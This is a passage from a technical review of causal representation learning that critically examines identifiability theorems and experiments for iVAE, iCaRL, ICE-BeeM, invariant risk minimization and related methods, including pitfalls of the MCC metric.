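iCaRL recovers the latent variables with a model called NF-iVAE, which lets the dependence between them change across conditions. This is possible because Lu and colleagues add the outputs of a ReLU network to the statistics, and each condition can weight those outputs differently.

Each output adds one to the number of conditions required, and its weight must vary between conditions. If a dependence stayed fixed, its row in L would be all zeros, and the dependence would have to go into the baseline instead. If all 45 pairs among ten latent variables changed their dependence separately, the network would need at least 45 outputs. With two further statistics per variable, the requirement would rise from 21 conditions to 66.

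The network's cross-derivatives are zero within each of its linear pieces, so the proof follows iVAE's everywhere except at the boundaries between pieces. If the mixing functions are smooth enough, the conclusion extends to the boundaries by continuity.

(The proof also cites a condition that no weighted combination of the statistics is constant over any region. The network violates this condition when the statistics include z₁, …, zₙ, because its output equals a weighted sum of them on each piece. This does not invalidate the proof, which needs only that no combination is constant everywhere.)

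So the step is valid, but the guarantee depends on changes of slope between the network's linear pieces. Within one piece, the exponential of a weighted sum is a product of one-variable functions, so the network can create dependence only through those changes. Many natural kinds of dependence are smooth. For example, Gaussians with a changing correlation have the additional statistic z₁z₂, whose cross-derivative is 1 everywhere.

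If the extra statistic were exactly z₁z₂, the theorem's conclusion would be false. Any invertible linear blend of Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, with its own changing covariances, so we could not distinguish the blends from the originals with any amount of data. A ReLU network can approximate z₁z₂ as closely as we like on any bounded region, but the network's cross-derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The theorem therefore covers every network in a sequence of ever closer approximations to z₁z₂, but not z₁z₂ itself. In the three-country example, a large network could fit the data almost perfectly using shape and pasture, and just as well using blends of the two.

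### Can an exponential family approximate anything?

A common defense of the prior is that exponential families can approximate any density. Lu and colleagues argue that a ReLU network can capture arbitrary dependence because it can approximate any function. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that ICE-BeeM can approximate any positive conditional density to any accuracy, provided the input and the auxiliary variable range over compact sets.

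However, a better approximation needs more statistics, which in turn require more conditions. ICE-BeeM improves its approximation by extracting more features from the input, possibly more than the input has dimensions. The theorems that recover individual features assume that there are no more features than input dimensions. When there are more, Khemakhem and colleagues prove only that the features of two models are linearly related. ICE-BeeM therefore has no theorem that combines unlimited approximation with recovery of individual features.

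The same trade-off appears when the latent variables are independent. Suppose one of them is body size in herds of calves and adults, so its density has two peaks. If we model the density as the exponential of a polynomial, two peaks require degree four, so k = 4. With ten such variables, iVAE needs 41 conditions instead of 21. Three peaks require degree six and 61 conditions.

Adding more conditions may not satisfy the theorem's requirement. Any C positive densities of one variable can be written exactly as an exponential family with at most C − 1 statistics, using the first density as the baseline and the differences between the log-densities as the statistics. If the densities change in an unrestricted way, each variable may need all C − 1 statistics, and the theorem then requires n(C − 1) + 1 conditions. With 21 conditions and ten variables, that is 201. But adding conditions to reach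 201 could raise k, the number of statistics per variable, to 200, and the requirement would then be 2,001. When k grows this way, the theorem always requires more conditions than are available if there are two or more variables.

Restricting the shape of each hidden variable's distribution is less serious than requiring the variables to be independent. For independent variables, the theorem of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner does not assume an exponential family and needs only 2n + 1 suitable conditions. No comparable theorem recovers each variable separately when the dependence between them changes arbitrarily, and the Gaussian blends show that none can without further assumptions.

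### Moving the independence to the noise

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Latent Causal Content for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, let the latent variables cause one another and assume independence only for the noise terms behind them. (This is a different group from the one behind the causal semantic generative model.) Their model divides the latent variables into content z_c, such as the animal's shape, and style z_s, such as the pasture:

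z_c = g_c(n_c)

z_s = g_s(z_c, n_s)

x = f(z_c, z_s) + ε

Content causes both the label and the style. Under latent covariate shift, the distribution of content can change between environments while the distribution of the label given content stays the same.

Substituting the first two equations into the third makes the noise-free input a function of n_c and n_s alone. These noise terms are independent within each environment, so they can be recovered using iVAE's theorem. The auxiliary variable is the environment without the label, so the model never conditions on Y, and it is not a problem for Y to have two causes. However, labels no longer add to the number of conditions, so ten noise terms with changing means and variances require 21 environments.

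Recovering the noise does not recover the whole model. Suppose z_c = n_c and z_s = z_c + n_s. A second model can set z_s = n_s and use the mixing function f′(z_c, z_s) = f(z_c, z_c + z_s). Both produce the same photographs, although pasture depends on shape in the first and not in the second. (The paper prints n_c in place of n_s in this example.)

Liu and colleagues therefore aim to recover only the content, z_c. They use the label to identify which noise terms belong to the content, because n_c affects the label and n_s does not. This determines z_c up to an invertible transformation, which is enough to predict Y.

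The approach excludes cases where shape influences pasture differently in different environments. iVAE's theorem requires the same mixing function in every environment, and here that function includes g_s, so only the noise can change the strength of the correlation between shape and pasture. If cows tend to stand on grass in one country and on sand in another, the noise terms reach the photograph through different functions, and the theorem does not apply.

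The model also assumes that the label does not cause any of the latent variables. In the three-line example, X₂ = X₁ + N₂ + N₃, so the recovered noise terms would be X₁ and N₂ + N₃. The second contains N₂, the part of Y that X₁ does not explain. A method that selects noise terms by their dependence on the label would therefore keep both, and so retain all the information in the spurious variable X₂.

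Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real applications may not offer enough environments, so they add a weight to the training objective that pushes the recovered noise terms towards independence. This can't replace the missing environments, because wrong solutions can also have independent noise terms.

### Causal relations without a parametric family

In *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) study what a learner can recover when the latent variables influence one another and these influences change between environments. They assume neither independence nor an exponential family.

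Their answer depends on the Markov network of the latent variables, a graph without arrows in which two variables lack an edge if they are independent given all the others. For smooth, positive densities, a missing edge means that the log-density has a cross-derivative of zero for that pair. The network generally links each variable to its causes, its effects, and any other variables that share an effect with it.

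The theorem requires 2n + m + 1 environments, where m is the number of edges. In the proof, if two recovered variables have no edge between them, the cross-derivative of the recovered log-density with respect to those variables is zero in every environment. Written in terms of the true variables, this derivative is a weighted sum of n slopes, n curvatures and m cross-derivatives of the true log-density. If these 2n + m quantities change in enough independent directions across environments, every weight must be zero, which limits how the true variables can mix. The learner must also choose a model with the fewest edges among all those that fit.

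Zhang and colleagues prove that such a learner recovers the Markov network, up to the numbering of the variables. Each recovered variable depends on one true variable and possibly on that variable's "intimate neighbours". An intimate neighbour of zᵢ has an edge to zᵢ and to all of zᵢ's other neighbours.

If shape and pasture are the only latent variables and an edge links them, each is the other's intimate neighbour, so the theorem allows them to mix. This agrees with the Gaussian example, where no method could separate them. If shape instead influences both pasture and gait, and no edge links those two, then shape has no intimate neighbours and the learner can recover it separately. The recovered pasture variable may still contain shape, but this does not affect a predictor that uses only shape.

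Denser networks require more environments and can leave the recovered variables more mixed. For ten variables in a chain, which has nine edges, the theorem requires 30 environments. If every variable has an edge to every other, there are 45 edges and the theorem requires 66 environments, yet each recovered variable may still be a mixture of all ten hidden variables.

In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) add the label Y to this graph and aim to recover three groups of latent variables: the causes of Y, the effects of Y, and the other causes of those effects. In their example, Y indicates whether a picture shows a horse. The horse's head belongs to the first group, a saddle to the second, and part of the background to the third.

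Their theorem recovers each group as a block if intimate neighbours always belong to the same group. It needs as many environments as the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, and enough variation between labels. Invariant prediction would need exactly the block of causes. However, the theorem guarantees only that the recovered variables can be divided into three such blocks, and it gives no way to tell which one contains the causes.

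Requiring every edge to change also conflicts with invariance. Suppose Y has two causes that are not otherwise linked. The edge between them then comes entirely from the distribution of Y given its causes. If that distribution is the same in every environment, the cross-derivative for this edge never changes (it is −1 everywhere in the two-cause example), and the assumption fails. The theorem of Ng and colleagues therefore excludes two invariant causes linked only through Y, while ICE-BeeM can handle this kind of fixed dependence.

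Ng and colleagues allow the distribution of Y given its causes to change, so they do not rely on invariance. They use unlabelled data from the test environment to estimate how the relations among the blocks have changed there, and then predict Y from all three blocks. This uses the effects of Y instead of discarding them, but the method needs many labelled environments and assumes that only a few parameters change between them.

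The experiments used two image benchmarks, Office-Home and PACS. On Office-Home, the method beat the best earlier method by about one percentage point on average. Each benchmark has only four environments, one of which is unlabelled. The theorem needs five even for two latent variables with no edge between them, so it cannot explain the improvement.

### Doing without an auxiliary variable

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) does not require a minimum number of environments. It assumes that the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians and that the mixing function is piecewise affine, made up of linear pieces with constant shifts, as in a ReLU network. The learner does not observe which Gaussian produced each input and need not know how many Gaussians there are. The latent variables can depend on one another,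 even within a single Gaussian.

Although only one overall distribution is available, the earlier constructions of wrong answers do not apply, because they bend the latent space smoothly and a piecewise affine function cannot do that. On any patch where the mixing function is affine, the density of the inputs is part of a Gaussian mixture density. Such a density is analytic, so its values on one small patch determine it everywhere. Two models that agree on the patch must therefore have the same latent distribution up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift).

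Kivva and colleagues show that if the mixing function meets a stronger condition, the same affine map also relates the two mixing functions. Wu obtained the same kind of result for Gaussian mixtures, as described earlier. Such a result does not separate shape from pasture, because applying any invertible affine map to a Gaussian mixture gives another Gaussian mixture.

Recovering each latent variable up to order, scale and shift requires further assumptions about the mixture. For example, it would be enough if the latent variables were independent within each Gaussian and each variable's variance changed by a different factor between two of the Gaussians. But this again assumes conditional independence, now given the unobserved Gaussian component instead of the environment.

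Kivva and colleagues argue that their assumptions do not reduce flexibility, because Gaussian mixtures and ReLU networks can approximate any distribution. This argument has the same problem as NF-iVAE. If the true mixing function is smooth, one ReLU network can approximate it and another can approximate an alternative function that bends the latent space. Both networks can fit as closely as we like, but the theorem compares only models that fit exactly.

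When the assumptions hold, recovering the variables up to an affine map still helps find invariant causes, because it turns a nonlinear problem into a linear one. Invariant risk minimization has a guarantee for linear representations, so a learner could apply it to the recovered variables. This would require environment labels again, along with sufficiently diverse environments and a linear relation between Y and its causes.

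## What cannot be recovered: impossibility results and approximate fits

Recovering latent variables requires strong assumptions about their distribution. Invariant risk minimization makes no such assumptions, because it only looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that a predictor can very nearly meet this condition and still rely on spurious features in a new environment.

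### How invariant risk minimization fails

In their model, the label y is 1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. It sets the means of two groups of Gaussian features:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²·I)

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²·I)

The input is x = f(z_c, z_e), where f is injective. The invariant features z_c have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The d_e environmental features z_e have parameters μ_e and σ_e, which can both change between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each of E environments. The "optimal invariant predictor" is the best predictor that uses only z_c.

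If f and the representation are linear and E > d_e, every representation that meets the condition ignores z_e, except in degenerate cases. If instead E ≤ d_e and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation meets the condition, uses z_e, and has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor.

For example, let z_e be the greenness and brightness of the background, each with variance 1. The means for cows are (2, 1) in one country and (1, 2) in another, and the means for camels are the negatives of these. The sum of the two features, divided by √2, has a mean of 2.12 for cows in both countries. The best classifier based on this sum is the same in both, so the sum meets the condition. If the labels are balanced, this classifier mislabels 1.7 per cent of the animals, while one based on a shape feature with means of 1 and −1 and variance 1 mislabels 16 per cent. In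 a third country, where the means for cows are (−1, −2), the background classifier mislabels 98 per cent. Including that country in training would have ruled out the background classifier.

With a nonlinear f, having more than d_e environments is no longer enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a failing predictor as follows:

1. Draw a ball around the mean of z_e for each label in each training environment, with a radius slightly larger than the typical distance of a sample from its mean.
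2. If z_e lies inside a ball, the representation outputs only z_c. Otherwise, it outputs both z_c and z_e.
3. The classifier on top uses the weights that ordinary training would choose for all the features.

When σ_e = 1 and the radius is √(ε·d_e) for some ε > 1, the share of training data outside the balls is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, p is about 4 in a million. The predictor is identical to the optimal invariant predictor on all the other data. The penalty in the practical version of invariant risk minimization is proportional to p², so it is almost zero.

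In a new environment whose means are far enough from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls. The predictor then uses the environmental features as an ordinary classifier would. If the relation between these features and the label reverses strongly enough, the predictor mislabels at least about 97.5 per cent of inputs. This error rate also assumes that the ordinary classifier's weights on z_e work reasonably well in every training environment.

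The theorem guarantees that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. The representation has to change abruptly at the edge of each ball, and a network trained by gradient descent may never learn to do that. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version can also fail to find the right invariance in very simple problems, even with unlimited data.

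iVAE's theorem does not cover this model either. The means of the invariant features change with the label, but their variances never change.

### What invariance leaves undetermined

Even if invariance did determine the right predictor, it might not reveal the latent variables. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (Bing, Wahl and colleagues, 2023) studies this question in a very favourable setting. The latent variables Z can cause one another and Y, but Y causes none of them. All noise is additive, and the input is X = g(Z) for an injective g. Each environment comes from an intervention that sets every latent variable to a chosen value, and every combination of values occurs in some environment. The learner minimises the worst-case squared error of f(g⁻¹(X)).

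The combined predictor is then unique on all possible inputs. If a predictor differs from the correct one at some input, its error under the intervention that produces that input exceeds the variance of the noise on Y. The correct predictor's error never exceeds that variance.

But the learner cannot tell how to split this predictor into f and g⁻¹. For any invertible function Ψ,

f(g⁻¹(X)) = (f∘Ψ⁻¹)((Ψ∘g⁻¹)(X))

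The right-hand side makes the same predictions from the latent variables Ψ(Z), which could be arbitrary blends of the true ones. Bing and colleagues note that this is harmless if the only goal is to predict Y.

They then consider additional assumptions. Requiring Y to be a linear function of its causes barely helps. If Y = Z₁ + Z₂ plus noise, we can replace the two causes with Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₂ + (Z₁ + Z₂)². Y is still linear in the new variables, because linearity restricts only the one combination that Y depends on. If the target had at least as many dimensions as there are latent variables, an existing theorem would allow recovery, but that theorem does not use invariance. Bing and colleagues suggest also assuming that g is linear, but this is not enough without a further assumption such as sparsity.

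These results limit what a model can learn by predicting Y alone. iVAE must also reproduce the distribution of X in every condition, which provides information about the latent variables that the prediction error does not contain.

### Invariances that do allow recovery

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, reach a more positive conclusion by using invariances of the latent variables themselves. Two photographs of the same animal share the exact values of its shape variables. Photographs from two countries may share only the distribution of shapes, and two moments in a time series may share the rule by which a variable changes. The paper also covers cases where the best classifier on some group of variables has the same error in every environment.

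Yao and colleagues prove block identifiability for each invariant group of latent variables, provided the encoder keeps enough information about the input and preserves the known invariance. The learner has to know which observations share an invariance and how many variables each group contains. Yao and colleagues show that 30 earlier identifiability results are special cases of their theory.

An important condition in their definition of invariance is that any function that depends on a variable outside the group must break the invariance. Photographs of the same animal against two unrelated backgrounds meet this condition, because a function that always has the same value in both photographs cannot depend on the background.

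Weaker forms of invariance may not meet this condition. A shared distribution does not meet it in the earlier example where we rotated two Gaussian shape variables by an angle that depends on pasture. Equal prediction error does not meet it in the example with greenness and brightness, where the background classifier has an error of 1.7 per cent in both training countries.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Bing and colleagues want to recover each latent variable separately, and their function Ψ might mix variables only within one block, which block identifiability allows. The main difference is that Yao and colleagues assume an invariance strong enough to exclude any mixing with variables outside the block. They compare this assumption to sufficient variability, and both need to be checked in each application.

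### When a model fits almost perfectly

The positive theorems compare models that match the observed distribution exactly, which no trained model does. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log-probability between two distributions, is a standard measure of the mismatch. In the earlier example where environments barely differed, a model that blends shape and pasture in equal parts fits two environments exactly, and its KL divergence in the third is only about 0.0000014.

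Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied this problem for classifiers of the form

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all labels y′. The network turns the input into a vector f(x), its representation, and each label has a vector g(y). Many image classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map relates their representations. The proof subtracts the equation for a reference label, much as iVAE's proof subtracts a reference condition.

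Nielsen and colleagues proved that this conclusion can fail completely when the probabilities are only nearly the same. In the first of two models they construct, the label vectors point in different directions, and each input's representation lies closest to the vector of its correct label. The second model assigns the same directions to the labels in a different order and moves the representations to match. As the label vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the correct label, so their predictions converge. But their representations stay fixed, and no linear map relates them. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average linear correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001, where 1 means a perfect linear relation.

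They found a similar rearrangement in two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in the other. The two had almost equal test losses (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is evidence that networks with similar performance can have different representations. It is not evidence that networks with nearly identical predictions can, because the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions was about 1.1.

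The result is relevant to nonlinear independent component analysis because Hyvärinen and Morioka's method trains a very similar classifier, with time segments as labels. The construction works when the conditions hardly overlap, because classification is then nearly certain. Generative models such as iVAE have a related weakness. If photographs from two countries have almost nothing in common, a second model can blend the latent variables differently in each country and fit almost as well, so conditions need to overlap as well as differ.

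A stricter measure of fit can restore the guarantee. In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' logits, which are the scores f(x)·g(y) before conversion to probabilities. They proved that a small enough distance between logits does make the representations nearly linearly related. If both models give every label a probability of at least τ, the KL divergence also limits this distance:

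(logit distance)² ≤ [4(log τ)²/τ] · KL

For τ = 0.001, the factor in square brackets is about 190,000, so the bound is useful only if the KL divergence is tiny.

They tested this by training student networks to imitate a teacher network. On CIFAR-100, the students' representations had a correlation of 0.52 with the teacher's when the students minimised the KL divergence, and 0.76 when they minimised the squared logit distance. The two groups had nearly equal accuracy (48 and 49 per cent). On a synthetic dataset the correlations were 0.58 and 0.999, but there the second group also had the lower KL divergence, so better optimisation may explain part of the gap.

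### When the assumptions hold only approximately

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, point out that some theorems are fragile when the mixing function slightly violates their assumptions. Kivva and colleagues' theorem is one example, because piecewise affine functions can also approximate the wrong solutions that it excludes.

In a small experiment, Buchholz and Schölkopf used a piecewise linear function to twist two Gaussian latent variables by an angle that depended on their distance from the centre. They started a variational autoencoder at the true solution, but training moved it to a simple rotation of the data. The theorem rules out that solution, but the difference in fit was too small to outweigh the network's bias toward simple functions.

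They also proved a positive result for mixing functions that are close to local isometries, which preserve small distances. Let Θ measure how far the derivatives of f and its inverse are from pure rotations, averaged over the latent space. If the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian with a bounded range, and meet some technical conditions, then for small Θ

MCC ≥ 1 − C·Θ²

where C does not depend on f. Halving Θ therefore reduces the largest possible shortfall from perfect recovery to a quarter.

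The method selects the model closest to a local isometry among those that fit the data. A theorem from the study of elastic materials shows that the recovered variables are nearly a single rotation of the true ones. Linear independent component analysis can undo this rotation with a small error. The result requires no environments, but finding the closest model is a difficult optimisation problem. The result allows small violations of the assumption about f, but it does not cover an imperfect fit because it assumes that the learner knows the distribution of X exactly.

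### How much data recovery needs

In *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Lyu and Fu (2022) analysed the classifier-based method of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner without assuming unlimited data or perfectly flexible networks. They found that a more flexible network can represent the true solution more accurately but is harder to learn from limited data.

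Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives a formula for the number of samples N needed to reach an MCC of at least 1 − ε with probability 1 − δ:

N ∝ (n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²·Δ)

Here n is the number of latent variables and Δ measures how informative the auxiliary variable is. Halving the error should take four times as much data. The main result assumes that training finds the best possible fit to the sample.

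Jiang's simulations do not show the predicted improvement with more data. The error should be proportional to N to the power −0.5, but in the first configuration where the error fell, the exponent was −0.0014. At that rate, a hundred times more data would reduce the error by 0.6 per cent instead of 90 per cent. Jiang attributes this to imperfect optimisation and reports that the simulations closely match the predictions for n and Δ. But those matches are hard to interpret because the formula gives the amount of data needed to reach a given error, and more data barely changed the error.

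### Is removing spurious features always learnable?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, obtain more detailed results for a linear problem. The input has d dimensions and consists of an invariant part with k dimensions and a spurious part with d − k, at right angles to each other. The learner observes the input but does not know how to split it. In their central model,

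Y = w·X_inv + noise

X_sp = μ_e·Y + η

All variables are Gaussian, w has length 1, and the components of X_inv and η are independent with variance 1. Only μ_e changes between environments, so the strength of Y's effect on the spurious features varies. Unlike iVAE, the model keeps the distribution of the invariant features fixed.

If the differences between the vectors μ_e span all d − k spurious directions, the invariant part is the only k-dimensional subspace with a stable relation to Y. Spanning these directions requires at least d − k + 1 environments, or nine for two invariant and eight spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold in their linear model. With fewer environments, some combination of spurious features has the same relation to Y in every environment, so invariance cannot exclude it.

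Zhou and colleagues also estimate how much data the learner needs. Let γ measure how much the expected spurious features, given the invariant ones, differ between environments. If every spurious direction varies enough, the best achievable squared error is proportional to

k(d − k) / (N·E·γ²)

where N is the number of samples per environment and E is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. They also state that below a critical sample size, proportional to k(d − k)/(E·γ²), every method has a substantial error.

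This last claim cannot be right for k = 1. Given Y, the single cause has variance below 1, while every spurious direction has variance exactly 1. A learner who knows the model can use this difference to find the cause in one environment, even if γ is zero. The limit can therefore apply only to methods that do not use this difference.

A separate theorem concerns computing time and does not use the linear-Gaussian model. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a predictive direction that involves only a few of many input coordinates. Zhou and colleagues add one spurious feature to this search problem, with a different relation to Y in each environment. An exhaustive search can find the invariant direction from a moderate number of samples, but an efficient algorithm that did so would also solve the original problem. The result holds even with two environments.

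The added spurious feature is easy to detect because its covariance with Y changes between environments. All the difficulty comes from the original search, which would be just as hard without spurious features. The theorem therefore shows that adding environments does not make a hard search easy, but it does not show that spurious features are hard to remove. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their hardness assumption does not follow directly from established results.

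In the simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best efficient method. Variety mattered more than the amount of data. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features correctly selected from 20 to 100 per cent, while ten times more data increased it from 70 to 100 per cent. The standard set-up had 20 features, 4 of them invariant, and only four environments, although the condition for the linear model would require 17. But the learner only had to choose among 4,845 sets of four features, which is much easier than finding an unknown subspace.

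## Experiments in which the hidden variables are known

When researchers generate the data themselves, they can compare the recovered latent variables with the true ones. Most summarise the comparison with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

### How the MCC works and what it can hide

The MCC is the average absolute correlation between paired true and recovered latent variables. Each recovered variable is paired with a different true variable so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible. A model that recovers every variable up to order, scale and sign therefore scores 1.

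Lower scores are hard to interpret, and even high ones can hide failures, as these examples show.

| What the model recovers | MCC |
|---|---|
| The cubes of two Gaussian variables | 0.77 |
| Two uncorrelated variables, rotated by 45 degrees | 0.71 |
| Two uncorrelated variables, rotated by 18 degrees | 0.95 |
| Four of five variables perfectly, and the fifth with a correlation of 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Only which of two equally common environments the data point came from, where both variables have variance 1 and their means rise from 0 to 6 | 0.95 |

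The cubes count as perfect componentwise recovery, but they score only 0.77 because correlation measures linear relations. Equal blends of shape and pasture, which are useless for finding causes, score almost as high. No rotation of two uncorrelated variables with equal variances can score below 0.71. For n such variables the score is at least 1/√n, which is 0.45 for five variables and 0.32 for ten, so the same MCC is less impressive when there are fewer variables.

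The last row of the table matters because the encoders of iVAE and related models receive the environment as an input. If the means of the latent variables shift a lot between environments, a model can get a high MCC on the pooled data without learning anything from the photographs.

A high MCC in training also doesn't guarantee good predictions elsewhere. After the 18-degree rotation, the recovered shape variable has a correlation of 0.31 with pasture, so if the variance of pasture rises a hundredfold in a new country, the correlation between recovered and true shape falls from 0.95 to 0.29.

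### iVAE's simulations

Khemakhem and colleagues tested iVAE on simulated data that closely match their theorem. The data had five Gaussian latent variables in 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, with the segment as the auxiliary variable. The means stayed at zero, and each variable's variance took a new random value between 0.5 and 3 in every segment. A four-layer neural network mixed the latent variables into five observed ones, with a little added noise.

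iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95. A plain variational autoencoder failed to recover the latent variables, even though its network was the same except for the prior. So did two variants, the β-VAE and the β-TC-VAE, which add adjustable weights to the training objective to encourage separate latent variables. This is good evidence that the conditional prior makes the difference. Since the means never changed, knowing the segment alone could not have raised the score.

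For five variables with one statistic each, the theorem says six suitable segments are enough, and the simulation used 40. Khemakhem and colleagues also varied the number of segments from 10 to 50 and found that iVAE slightly outperformed Hyvärinen and Morioka's classifier. Because they never tested fewer than six segments, this experiment does not show what happens when there are too few.

A smaller example had two latent variables whose means and variances both changed across five segments, exactly the number the theorem requires. Khemakhem and colleagues report that iVAE recovered the variables up to a rotation and a sign flip, which they call trivial. By the theorem's standard, however, a rotation is harmless only if it is a multiple of 90 degrees, because any other rotation mixes the variables instead of just reordering them and flipping signs.

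Another experiment used data constructed so that the classifier would fail to separate the latent variables. One observed variable was identical to the second latent variable, and its mean changed so much between segments that the classifier could accurately identify the segments from that variable alone. iVAE still recovered the latent variables because it has to model the whole distribution of the data, not just the differences that identify a segment.

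Other simulations went beyond the theorem:

- The theorem assumes that the number of latent variables is known. In data with 15 latent variables and 80 observed ones, iVAE's training objective improved quickly until the model had about 15 latent variables and then levelled off. This suggests a way to estimate the number.
- Across different network sizes and learning rates, runs with a better training objective also tended to recover the latent variables better. Researchers could therefore use the objective to choose settings when the true variables are unknown.
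- With 100 discrete observed variables and 10 latent ones, iVAE did better than a plain variational autoencoder, although the theorem does not cover discrete data.

### LaCIM's simulation

LaCIM has to separate the causes of the target from the context, as well as recover the individual variables. Sun and colleagues simulated two causes, two context variables, a two-dimensional target and a four-dimensional input. They generated five datasets and trained the model 20 times on each. For comparison, they trained a version on the pooled data without environment labels.

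| Training data | MCC of the context | MCC of the causes |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, without environment labels | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Three environments | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Five environments | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Environment labels clearly helped. The benefit of using five environments instead of three is less clear, because the MCC of the causes fell in four of the five datasets and rose in the other.

The scores are moderate. Each group contains only two variables, so even with five environments, the recovered context variables score no higher than a 45-degree rotation of two uncorrelated variables would. With a correlation of 0.84, a recovered cause could still have a correlation of up to 0.54 with something unrelated to the true cause. Sun and colleagues report the MCC separately for each group, so the scores don't measure how much context remains in the recovered causes, which matters most for prediction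 in a new environment.

The simulation also violates two assumptions of LaCIM's theorem. The theorem assumes that the confounder takes a limited number of values, but the simulated one is continuous. It also assumes that the noise is independent of the latent variables, but in the simulation the latent variables determine how strong the noise is. The results therefore suggest that the method can work to some extent when these assumptions don't hold, but they don't test the theorem itself.

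The shifts between environments may have inflated the scores, too. The confounder's mean moves by about 10 from one environment to the next, while its standard deviation within each environment is 1. The means of all four latent variables depend linearly on the confounder. If Sun and colleagues computed the correlations across all environments together, part of the MCC may come just from knowing the environment.

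### iCaRL's regression test

Lu and colleagues' first synthetic study tests prediction in a new environment. It uses the three-line example, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The noise terms for X₁, Y and X₂ have standard deviations σ₁ = 1, σ₂ = 0 and σ₃, and only σ₃ varies between environments. σ₃ is 0.2 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 100 in the test environment, with 1,000 samples from each. In the main version, a random neural network turns X₁ and X₂ into ten observed variables. In a simpler version, the learner observes X₁ and X₂ directly.

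The table shows mean squared errors. The two "games" are variants of invariant risk minimization based on game theory. The last row is not from the paper but follows from the variance of Y, which is 1 in every environment.

| Method | Training error, nonlinear mixing | Test error, nonlinear mixing | Test error, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 220.79 | 0.00 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 0.08 | 149.60 | 0.00 |
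| Game with a fixed representation | 1.06 | 196.59 | 1.03 |
| Game with a learned representation | 1.00 | 170.46 | 1.07 |
| iCaRL | 0.29 | 28.16 | 1.00 |
| Always predicting zero | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With nonlinear mixing, iCaRL has by far the lowest test error of the trained methods. Its error also varies much less across runs, with a standard deviation of 2.54, compared with 229.97 for ordinary training. But its error is 28 times that of always predicting zero. A predictor that had found X₁ would have zero error, because Y equals X₁.

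This comparison would be wrong if Lu and colleagues had rescaled Y, but they mention no rescaling where they describe the data and training settings. The results also fit a variance of 1, since both games have training errors close to 1, which is what a model that had learned almost nothing would get.

A more serious problem is that Y has no noise. In the three-line example, X₂ improves the prediction only by providing information about the noise on Y, so when σ₂ = 0 the best weight on X₂ is zero. Ordinary training therefore gains no accuracy from using the spurious feature, and without mixing it predicts perfectly in the test environment. This means the experiment doesn't test whether invariant prediction avoids a spurious feature that improves predictions during training.

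The large errors with nonlinear mixing probably come from extrapolation instead. The standard deviation of X₂ is at most about 2.2 in training but about 100 in the test environment, so the networks receive inputs far outside their training range. Even a slight dependence on X₂ then causes a large error. If a model predicted X₁ plus a fraction w of the noise in X₂, its error would be 10,000w². The observed errors would correspond to a w of 0.15 for ordinary training, 0.12 for invariant risk minimization and 0.05 for iCaRL.

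iCaRL's theorem does not apply to this experiment either. Once Y is given, X₁ can take only one value, so it has no density and cannot follow the assumed exponential-family distribution. The random mixing network, which has six hidden units, may also violate the assumption that f is injective. Each unit is inactive on one side of a line, and where fewer than two units are active, the network can't transmit both X₁ and X₂. If the network's weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, at least three quarters of such networks have a region where this happens.

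Lu and colleagues also plotted the recovered variables against the true ones and found a close match. But iCaRL's encoder receives Y as an input, and here Y is the cause, so recovering X₁ is trivial. A version of iCaRL that uses a plain variational autoencoder had a test error of about 1,175. Its encoder doesn't receive Y, so some of iCaRL's advantage over it may come from being given the cause directly during training.

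### iCaRL's test with two causes

The second study has two latent variables, and both cause Y. Lu and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from each of four environments and compared iCaRL's model, NF-iVAE, with a plain variational autoencoder, iVAE and ICE-BeeM. In their plots, only NF-iVAE recovers the two causes separately. It also has a much higher MCC than iVAE and the plain variational autoencoder.

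This supports the argument for allowing dependence in the prior, but the study tests only the recovery of latent variables. Its data contain no spurious feature, so it can't show whether the method would exclude one.

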